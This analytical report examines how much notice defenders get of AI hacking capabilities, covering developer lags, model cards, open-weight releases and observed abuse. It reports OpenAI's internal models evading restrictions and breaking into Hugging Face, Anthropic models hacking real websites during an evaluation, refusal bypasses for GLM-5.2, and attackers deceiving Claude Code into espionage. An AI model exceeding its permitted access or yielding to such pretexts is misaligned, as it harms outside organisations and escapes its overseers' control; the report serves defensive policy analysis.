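Eight weeks passed between the first signs and OpenAI's public statement, but OpenAI did not knowingly stay silent for that whole time. In May, one team had seen models get around restrictions, but that did not establish that the models could break into another company. In June, the staff who received the alert didn't think it serious enough to stop the test. In July, the people running the response lacked information that colleagues already had. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

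OpenAI also learned that its own models had carried out the attack only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reconstructed the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave in August, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

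Anthropic also missed such signs. According to Zvi, it found 141,006 cases in one of its evaluations where a model had unintended internet access. In three incidents, models hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. The developer's date of knowledge, K, is therefore hard to determine even from inside the company. A monitoring tool may record the evidence weeks before anyone reads it, and whoever reads it may not be able to act on it.

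This case also shows that counting from public release can fail completely. The main model was never going to be released, so it has no nominal lag, yet it damaged an outside company. In the terms of the worked example, the harm came before wide availability, so its date replaces W. Hugging Face first learned of the capability from the break-in, so it had no usable window.

### Announcements without enough detail

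eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that after disclosing the attack on 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model the attacker had used, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. For other defenders, this was perhaps the most important missing fact. If the model was open-weight, anyone could already do the same, and defenders had no time left to prepare. If it was closed, they might have months, and the developer might be able to cut off the attacker's access.

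OpenAI's statement five days later answered that question but described the main model as "pre-release", which suggested that the company was preparing to launch it. A week later, OpenAI (2026) updated the statement to say that the model was an internal prototype and that no model due for release soon had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. A security chief who had read only the first version might have prepared for a launch that wasn't coming.

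OpenAI did not publish a technical report until 26 August, 36 days after the first statement. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that executives at AI companies were publicly asking for more detail by 24 July, and OpenAI had promised a report without giving a date. METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis the same day as OpenAI's report, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their review covers the intrusion but not the warning signs in May and June, for which the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

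One reason for the delay was that OpenAI was still investigating. Another was that publishing flaws before suppliers have fixed them helps attackers. Most defenders also didn't need a full reconstruction. A hospital could have used the statement of 21 July to argue for a bigger security budget, because the statement said plainly that models could now break into a real company without access to its source code. But the hospital would have needed more information to decide which equipment to replace first.

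Anthropic's report on Model 2 is long but gives network defenders little useful information. It concentrates on models acting against their developers' wishes, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Zvi finds it odd that hacking isn't among the main threats. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because the company's most concrete tests no longer detect improvements. Some of the detail that outsiders lacked was therefore unknown to Anthropic as well.

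### How much inside access is worth

Buck and Anders tried to quantify the advantage of working inside a frontier company. Their post, written in Buck's voice, compares a job at such a company, with all the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball showing everything Buck would otherwise know some months from now. Buck estimates that the crystal ball would have to reach about 2.5 months ahead to be as useful as the job for someone trying to make AI go well.

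The figure is a guess that Buck and Anders reached by considering three kinds of inside knowledge. They rate knowledge of safety methods and company attitudes most important, because companies publish little about how they train a model's character or respond to signs of trouble. Early knowledge of what models can do comes second, and technical secrets come last, partly because open-weight models are not far behind. Company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median answer, but nobody has done a proper survey, and Buck isn't very sure of the result.

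A hospital administrator would gain more from inside access than Buck, who already hears rumours and talks to company researchers, but much of what makes the access valuable to a safety researcher would be useless to a hospital. The estimate of 2.5 months therefore can't simply be added to the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking to give a hospital with inside information 6.5 to 9.5 months to prepare. On capabilities alone, Buck and Anders think that employees of AI companies don't currently learn much sooner than outsiders, because companies release models soon after finishing them.

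Employees don't know everything either. They learn about competitors' models when everyone else does, and companies limit which employees know about some projects. Employees can also misjudge their own work. ChatGPT's reception surprised even the people who built it. One reader replied that staff often work on an idea for years before the company knows whether it will succeed. Knowing about those ideas may help a researcher looking for hints, but it doesn't give a hospital the notice it needs, because many of them fail.

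Buck and Anders expect competition to keep the interval short for now. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because nobody else was close, and they doubt it could wait that long today. Competitive pressure would ease if one company got well ahead, for instance because its models were speeding up its own research. It could then keep its best models for internal use while selling weaker ones. Each month of secrecy would also hide more progress than it does now, because research would be faster.

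Events since May fit this only in part. Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models that they didn't plan to release, despite intense competition. But Model 2 was only slightly ahead of a public model, and OpenAI described its prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither case is the large gap that Buck and Anders worry about. Safety concerns can also lengthen the interval. In August, OpenAI was delaying its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. It said so publicly, which gave defenders notice before release.

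When a company releases a model sooner, defenders learn of a capability sooner, but so do rival developers, who can start training their own models on the new model's answers. If the release and an open-weight copy both come two months earlier, a hospital that waits for the release to start preparing gets no extra time before the copy appears.

### Whether internal training can start a window for outsiders

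A developer can start its own defensive work, such as guarding the weights more closely, as soon as it sees what a model can do. Others can start preparing during internal training only if someone tells them what the model can do.

Some outsiders do get early notice. JFrog knew of a flaw in its software by 8 July, 13 days before the public heard that OpenAI's models had been involved in anything. This notice was ideal because it went to one supplier and concerned one fault that the supplier could fix. METR tested models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so a few outsiders can learn about models while they are still internal. California already requires periodic reports on the risks of such models, and some developers have since let evaluators work inside the company. However, Europe's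 reporting rules may not cover a model like OpenAI's prototype.

A hospital gets none of this directly. It can reasonably assume that the leading companies have something better than what they sell, but that is always true and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. The assumption fails Toner's test for the same reason that a vague warning about bioweapons does.

Hugging Face is the hardest test of whether earlier notice was possible. A warning from OpenAI in late May would have given it about six weeks before the break-in, which might have been enough to withdraw exposed credentials and check its most sensitive systems. But in May nobody at OpenAI had reason to single out Hugging Face, and the flaws the models would use there were still unknown. OpenAI could have said only that its models were getting past their restrictions and that companies connected to the internet should take care.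 It could have given a more specific warning only from around 10 July, when the models started using Hugging Face credentials, and only if someone at OpenAI had been watching.

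## Do public release and published evaluations give enough notice?

Most defenders get no private warning from a developer, so they depend on model releases and published test results. A release alone reveals little about danger. Published results can give a hospital enough time, but only if they appear promptly and cover the closed model that first has the capability. Results for the open-weight model that later catches up come too late for anyone who needs months to prepare.

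### What a release tells a defender

Anyone can try a model from the day it is publicly released. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that by 25 June, two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had tested it and found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws in code. Hackers on Russian-language forums had also been trying it and were already discussing how easily they could get past its refusals, sometimes just by telling the model that they wanted to protect their own company.

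A hospital without a security team learns much less from a launch, because developers mostly advertise what customers will pay for. When Meta released its Muse Spark model on 8 April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the model was competitive with the leading models on many of the benchmarks Meta had published. A hospital can't learn from this which attacks have become feasible, who could now carry them out or what they would cost.

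Testing a closed model can also mislead defenders. Customers get a version with its safeguards on, so a defender who asks it to attack a test system may see only refusals. The defender needs to know what the model can do without safeguards, because an open-weight equivalent will probably have weak ones or none. Customers can't test this, but a testing institute can if the developer switches the safeguards off for it.

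### What makes a result usable

Defenders can't always work out what to do from test results, either. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores highly at reverse engineering. A company can't tell from the score whether to buy protection against reverse engineering or rewrite its plan for handling break-ins.

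Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind think the missing information is mostly about cost. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, and that expense has kept the most advanced attacks in the hands of rich groups. Defenders who know which expensive stages of an attack a model makes cheap know where they have lost protection. The team therefore examined over 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks, picked seven common kinds of attack and looked for the most expensive stages of each. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. They also criticized other tests for concentrating on exploiting flaws and often neglecting other stages where AI helps, such as researching a target and avoiding detection. The Gemini score is long out of date, but this criticism is less so.

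McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and expect that it would extend fairly easily to hacking. They ask developers to explain which threat a test is relevant to, what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and how people performed on the same test. Taken together, the two papers suggest that a defender needs five things from a result:

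- a named task, because a score on an unfamiliar benchmark means nothing to a hospital;
- a human comparison, which shows whether the model replaces a novice or a rare expert;
- the cost of an attempt, which shows how many attackers could afford it;
- whether the safeguards were on during the test;
- how far the test resembles a target with working defences.

Results published in the summer of 2026 for three open-weight models met these requirements to different degrees. The tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 included the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Z.ai published its results for GLM-5.3 in the model card, *GLM-5.3*.

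| What a defender needs | UK AISI on GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Z.ai on GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named task | Network attack: step 11 of 32 on average | Network attack: step 17 on average, all 32 steps in one of ten attempts | Exploit development: 130 of 869 tasks within six hours each |
| Human comparison | About 20 hours for an expert | About 20 hours for an expert | None |
| Cost | About $46 an attempt | Token limit only | Time limit only |
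| Safeguards | Barely hindered the tests | Did not prevent attempts | Not stated |
| Realism | No active defenders, no penalty for alarms | No active defenders, no penalty for alarms | Separate programs, no company network |

The Kimi K3 assessment was somewhat reassuring for defenders such as banks, but worrying for others, such as many clinics. Kimi K3 fell well short of the best closed models, which reached step 28.5 on average. It also failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. But UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once somebody had given it a way into the network, and many clinics have systems that fit this description.

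The comparison may also have made Kimi K3 look further behind than it was in practice. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Criminals who couldn't get around them might have found Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger model that refused to help.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that when developers test a model only with its safeguards on, it looks less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a way around the safeguards.

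### Results that come late or never

A developer can publish evaluation results before a model's general release, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. It can also publish them on release day, weeks later or not at all. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish a timeline of when they ran their tests and which audiences received the results at each stage. Without one, outsiders can only compare the date on a system card with the release date. For several well-known models from 2025 and 2026, those dates show little or no notice before release.

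| Model | Public release | Published results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | None by 9 April 2025 | About two weeks or more |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | No card of its own | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | A week later, apparently for the same underlying model | 7 days |
| Grok 4.20 | By 19 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | At least 47 days |
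| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | No card of its own | – |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | Up to 20 days |

Grok 4 is the clearest case of safety documentation appearing after release. xAI launched the model on the evening of 9 July, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), and eight days later Fortune (2025) reported that it still had no system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, which is the date of its latest update, but AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* confirms that the company published its first model card around then.

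The launch date for Grok 4.20 is less certain. The best evidence is a blogger's log, akimakimov's *AGI Progress Journal*, which lists the launch under 19 February. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April 2025 that a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was forthcoming, but it still hadn't appeared a week later. OpenAI's card for its Deep Research tool had also come out weeks after the tool.

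Meta may not have been late in publishing its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The report is dated 28 April, but Meta's release-day post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), already refers to it, so an earlier version may have existed. Meta wrote in the post that tests had shown strong safeguards across all the risks it measured, but left out the report's most important finding, that Muse Spark without those safeguards had probably reached Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons.

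A delay of 42 days uses up a third of a four-month lag, or a fifth of a seven-month one. The hospital in the worked example had to hear about the capability within a month of release to finish on time, so with a delay like Grok 4's it would have been about 12 days late. But a late card does less harm if another company has already published results for a model of similar ability. The delay matters most when the model is the first to reach a new level of ability, and outsiders can't easily judge whether it is until they see the results.

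Companies sometimes justify a missing card by treating a new product as a version of a model they have already tested. OpenAI's Pro models are probably the ordinary models set up to run several lines of reasoning and select the best. For GPT-5, OpenAI said that results for the ordinary version were strong proxies for the Pro version. Parv Mahajan and a co-author, in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, object that the extra computing can raise a model's scores on dangerous tasks. They accidentally ran GPT-5.2 Pro on a biology benchmark, spending $6,000, and it did considerably better than they expected from the ordinary version. They estimate that GPT-5.2 Pro was the best model at some biology tasks for about two months, and they could find no published safety tests of it.

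OpenAI had treated the difference as important before, when it tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately in biology because the ordinary version was already near a risk threshold. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* shows that a company can report on such a mode separately. Meta found that longer reasoning improved the model's performance on biology and chemistry tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but kept the same risk rating.

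Google's update to Deep Think, a mode for difficult problems, scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said it had also run more. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

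A model card published on time can still omit what defenders need. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that over 90 per cent covered technical subjects, while fewer than half covered many of the subjects most important for safety. Published results can also change. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* on 12 August 2026 and corrected several results five days later, including one for hacking.

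### Three open-weight models in the summer of 2026

With a closed model, a late result leaves defenders less time before the capability spreads. With an open-weight model, it may leave them none.

| Model | Opened to users | Results on hacking | Weights public | Notice before weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | About 17 July, from UK AISI | 16 June | −31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 23 July, from UK AISI and CAISI | 27 July | 4 days |
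| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 14 August, from Z.ai | About 28 August | About 14 days |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June (Çelebi, 2026, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.2 open model with strong coding performance*). UK AISI's post is undated, but it mentions the plans for Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July, and Clark (2026) was already discussing the post in *Import AI 465* on 20 July. By then, attackers had been able to use GLM-5.2 for a month. The private tests appeared before the post, but still after the weights were released.

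Defenders had earlier evidence of the capability itself. On UK AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, which came out 131 days earlier, on 5 February. A hospital that needed five months and started when Opus 4.6 came out would have finished 19 days after GLM-5.2's release. If it had waited for UK AISI's results, it would have finished six months after GLM-5.2's release.

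UK AISI's results were still useful because they showed that a capability known from closed models had spread. A hospital that waited for such results before starting a five-month project would be starting late, but they are a good reason to speed up work it has already begun or to disconnect a vulnerable machine before the replacement arrives.

The testers published their results for Kimi K3 before the weights were available, but publishing early meant they had less evidence. They had to work quickly, Moonshot's hosting allowed them to run only some of their tests, and they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. UK AISI planned to run fuller tests once the weights were released.

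Four days might overstate the notice defenders had. Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped the testers from using it to attack systems, so they might not have stopped a criminal with an account either. Until the weights came out, Moonshot could still monitor and ban its customers. But for a defender worried about criminals who would take that risk, the relevant date is 16 July, and the assessment came a week after it.

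Z.ai gave the most notice of the three. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it published the model's hacking scores and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the leading American models at finding flaws but well behind them at turning flaws into working attacks.

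Some defenders could do a lot in two weeks. A maintainer who learns of one specific flaw may be able to fix it in days. Z.ai published a record of flaws its models had found and offered to scan projects for their maintainers. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports 2,436 flaws across 269 open-source projects. But a hospital that started five months' work on 14 August would not have finished until mid-January.

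The delay was also less of a barrier than it appears. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training, so a well-funded group could in principle have started similar training on the public GLM-5.2 weights in June. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but wrote that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The model card also omits the results of the two weeks of safety testing, so readers can't tell whether the partners found anything worrying. GLM-5.3's weights are now public, and its download page shows more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

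### From publication to belief

A published result gives a hospital notice only when someone there hears about it and finds it credible. UK AISI writes for readers with technical knowledge of AI, so a sector body such as Health-ISAC has to turn the findings into advice for hospitals. Its bulletin on Mythos Preview appeared the month after Anthropic announced the model. Someone at the hospital with a budget then has to believe the advice, and so does the supplier who must write any fix.

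In the worked example, the evaluation appeared a month after release, which left the hospital just enough time to finish the work. If a sector body took another month to pass the evaluation on, the hospital would finish a month late. If the finance director then waited two months for a second opinion, the hospital would finish three months late, even with no delays in the work itself.

A sceptical manager can reasonably hesitate, arguing that success on a simulated network proves little about a real one. In June, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-made attack programs researchers had found in actual use weren't very good. Different readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's failure to take full control in any of the 41 tasks as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may be exaggerated.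 Someone running a small clinic who had read about the success on the simulated network would have good reason to disagree.

Many of the people giving warnings have something to gain. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably speed up attacks considerably. Brockman may well be right, but OpenAI competes with those models. Developers can also have reasons to understate danger. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. A hospital that can't judge such claims itself has good reason to prefer a government institute's results, but with GLM-5.2 that meant waiting an extra month.

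Results also compete with other news for attention. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), published the day after the joint assessment, notes that Washington and Beijing had spent the week arguing over whose models people should use. An administrator following that debate could easily have missed the part of the assessment about weakly defended networks.

Official guidance helps because an organisation can follow it without understanding the tests. UK AISI points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and use AI in defence. A manager can use the advice to decide what kind of work to do and the measured lag to set a rough deadline. A budget holder needs both, since security work without a deadline is easy to put off.

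### Does publication help attackers?

Criminals can read evaluation results too, and may learn which model is worth downloading or that a closed model is worth stealing. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge when publication does more good than harm. It covers AI research in general, including code and trained models, but the same considerations apply to test results.

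How much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It is most useful to attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but couldn't have discovered it themselves. How much it helps defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution after hearing the news, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread. "Sounding the alarm" helps only if defenders didn't already know about the problem.

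Software flaws usually do well by this standard. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates can then deliver it to many users. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to resemble the locks more often than the software, because it often exploits how people live and work. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

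Hacking is therefore one of the better subjects for publication, although an old hospital scanner that nobody can update is more like a lock. The type of information published also matters. A working attack program is immediately useful to a criminal, while the fact that a model can complete a 20-hour network attack is mostly useful to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this distinction, because knowing the size of the explosion helps people build better bunkers and knowing the design of a uranium centrifuge does not.

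For a model that is already public, test results probably tell attackers little. Hackers were sharing ways around GLM-5.2's refusals about three weeks before UK AISI published anything about it, while the hospitals hadn't heard what the model could do. Evaluators should still be careful about justifying publication on the grounds that someone else would have published anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make, because otherwise each researcher can point to the others to justify releasing something harmful.

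The objection is stronger before release, when an announcement might attract thieves or encourage rivals to copy a model. Even then, testers can announce the level of capability and withhold the details. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive material out of the public report, giving it to an independent body such as a government testing institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. The exact prompts and tools that drew out a model's abilities are worth withholding because an attacker could reuse them. Defenders don't need these if someone trustworthy has checked them, but they still need to know the task, how the model compared with humans, and the cost.

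OpenAI announced a level of this kind in February 2026, when it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Four months later, GLM-5.2 matched that model on UK AISI's narrow tasks. The classification revealed no method that attackers could use, and hospitals could have treated its date as the start of their time to prepare. But they would have needed much more explanation to know that they should.

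## Why does the first observed abuse come so late, and should anyone wait for it?

A hospital that finds test results unconvincing can wait for a real attack, which is the most persuasive evidence but usually the last to arrive. When developers and governments reported AI-run hacking in 2025 and 2026, most of the activity had been going on for one to three and a half months, and careful attackers can stay hidden much longer. Waiting is therefore reasonable for defences that take days to put in place, but not for the hospital's five-month project.

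### From an attack to an accepted pattern

Five things have to happen before most defenders treat abuse as an established fact:

1. An attacker uses a model to do harm.
2. The victim or the model's developer detects the attack.
3. Somebody recognises that AI was involved.
4. Somebody reports this publicly.
5. Officials and managers accept that the case is part of a pattern.

The date O in the formulas therefore includes the delays in detection, recognition and publication. Sceptical defenders start even later, because they also take time to be convinced.

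Spies who copy files without disrupting anything give their victim little reason to look for them. Even when the victim notices, an AI agent's intrusion may look like any other, because the agent uses the same stolen passwords and known flaws as a human hacker. Investigators then need time to find other victims, and may keep quiet so the attackers don't learn what they know. Even then, a manager can dismiss a single case as a curiosity.

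Either the victim or the developer may discover the abuse first. Hugging Face recognised that an AI agent had attacked it before anyone knew whose model the agent used. In the best-documented espionage case, the developer noticed the misuse of its model and then told the victims.

### What a developer can see

The developer of a closed model receives every request its customers make, so it can search them for signs of crime. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent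 of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

Anthropic could see the requests but did not immediately recognize the attack. The attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. According to Anthropic's full report, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but the deception had worked long enough to get the campaign started. Anthropic gives no date for the first misuse, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took.

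Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November. If "mid-September" means the 15th, that was 59 days after detection and 49 days after the ten-day investigation ended. The organisations that Anthropic contacted were told privately weeks before the public. In an earlier case, in June 2025, Anthropic identified a criminal using Claude for break-ins. It published a report on 27 August, 58 to 87 days later.

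A downloaded model leaves no such record with its developer. The requests stay on the attacker's computers, so investigators must infer the use of AI from what the victim's systems recorded. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists the signs they look for ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI). An AI agent tends to make decisions very fast, rewrite failed requests almost immediately and try new passwords as soon as it finds them. These signs are useful but not conclusive, because ordinary attack software is also fast and a patient attacker could slow an agent down.

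Investigators can learn more if they see the attacker's own equipment. In July 2026, a developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free program that directs AI models through the stages of a break-in. Its stated purpose was authorised security testing. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to a closed or open-weight one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that analysis of installations controlled by attackers found mostly Chinese models, and that DeepSeek's cheap Flash models were by far the most common. This probably describes careless attackers better than careful ones. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, and a professional spy would be less likely to leave one exposed.

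Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 2026) that attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because dedicated teams would monitor the models and block attackers. He uses this to argue for making closed models widely available to defenders. It is also a problem for anyone waiting to observe abuse, because as open-weight models improve, attackers have less need for the services where developers could catch them, and developers' reports may cover a shrinking share of the abuse. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used, although it thinks the espionage case probably reflects how attackers use other frontier models too.

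Developers still see a wide range of misuse. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists 37 of Anthropic's labels for groups and operations under the company's misuse report of 1 September 2026. Defenders can learn a lot from such a report about what state hackers were trying last summer, but it is less useful for deciding whether criminals have started using a particular downloaded model.

### How long the reports took

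The British, American and Japanese authorities all described a rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026. Most gave only the month the activity started, so the intervals below are ranges.

| Activity | Earliest date given | Public report | Interval | Basis for attributing it to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Detected mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025, Anthropic | About 59 days | The developer's own records |
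| Attacks with ARTEX | August 2026, "at least" | 13 November 2026, FBI | 74–104 days | Traces of the tool, attackers' installations |
| Rise in AI-assisted attacks seen by Britain | September 2026 | 24 November 2026, NCSC | 55–84 days | Incidents reported by organisations |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | October 2026, "at least" | 5 December 2026, FBI | 35–65 days | Behaviour of the attackers, FBI investigations |
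| Surge in Japanese data breaches | October 2026 | 26 October 2026, National Cybersecurity Office | Up to 25 days | An official judgement that AI use is likely |

The ARTEX interval overstates how long the public had to wait for any news. Autumn-27 withdrew the program on 8 October, after others had reported its abuse, so some defenders could have known at least 36 days before the FBI's warning. The withdrawal made little difference because copies were already circulating elsewhere.

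Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a rise in AI-driven attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered attacks with tools such as ARTEX, which attackers ran on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC says AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. It doesn't credit AI with new kinds of attack, and stresses that none of the weaknesses were new.

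Three weeks earlier, at the launch of the NCSC's annual report on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Yet the NCSC later dated its "marked rise" to September, so the rise had begun between 34 and 63 days before Horne spoke. Both statements may be true, because attackers could have used AI more often against old weaknesses while leaving the newly found flaws alone. But a manager who took the earlier statement as a sign that AI attacks had not yet increased would have been wrong.

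Japan has the best numbers, though they count reported leaks of personal data through unauthorised access, not AI attacks. Companies there must report a leak within three to five days of discovering it (Nippon.com Staff, *Double Trouble*, 2026). The regulator's table shows 166 such reports in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October (Personal Information Protection Commission, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, 2026). The daily rate rose from about ten in September to 52 in October.

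The table contains no information about AI. It includes suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones, and a company and its contractor may both report the same incident. Many customers of a cloud provider can also report the same break-in, so attacks may have increased less than reports. Since the reporting deadline starts at discovery, some breaches reported in October may have happened much earlier.

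ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office found attackers working systematically through the country's public web systems, breaking in where they could and quickly copying personal data. The office thought the attackers were probably using AI to study and break into their targets. Without waiting to be certain, the government warned businesses on 9 October, 17 days before publishing this judgement, because companies need to secure their websites whether or not attackers use AI.

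Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI's 5 December warning didn't name the agencies attacked or the people responsible. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools. A hospital can't estimate its own chance of an attack from either statement.

People can also see AI attacks where there are none. The FBI's ARTEX warning appeared on 13 November, during several days of disruptions, including a Microsoft 365 outage, a halt to flights across the United States and problems at large banks. Stanton (2026) found in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not connected any of the outages to ARTEX or to AI, and that several had ordinary technical causes. Someone waiting for a visible AI disaster could easily have mistaken these disruptions for one.

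### When one case becomes a pattern

For many defenders, acceptance has taken longer than all the earlier steps. The NCSC reported a marked rise 376 days after Anthropic reported on the espionage campaign. Not all of this was delay, since the NCSC dates the rise only to September 2026, but a defender who believed the first report would have had plenty of time to prepare. A hospital that started its five months of work on 13 November 2025 would have finished in mid-April 2026, more than three months before the earliest ARTEX attacks the FBI describes.

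The first observed abuse doesn't have to come too late. Frontier models are often the first that can carry out a new kind of attack, and while only closed models can do it, their developers have a chance to catch the abuse before the capability spreads. But few hospitals would have acted on a report about Chinese spies attacking some thirty large targets. A wave of attacks on ordinary organisations would convince them, but that evidence didn't exist until the attacks were happening.

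### How long hidden attacks can last

The cases in the table are too few to show how long AI abuse typically stays hidden, and they include only abuse that investigators have found. The best-measured comparison is zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Victims have trouble spotting these attacks for a similar reason, since they don't know what to look for and their antivirus software isn't set up to detect it.

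Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș published their measurements of zero-day attacks in 2012 as *Before We Knew It*. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes their method. They used data from the antivirus company Symantec, whose customers could agree to share a record of the programs they downloaded, whether or not anyone yet knew that a program was harmful. Between 2008 and 2011, this produced records of about 300 million files on 11 million computers. Bilge and Dumitraș took flaws that had since become public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched the old records for each file's first appearance. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

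"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of 11 million computers, found 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws became public. Nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of them. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw was disclosed, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. The attacks on 15 of the flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers, which helps explain why nobody noticed. Large attacks can also stay hidden. The Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without being detected.

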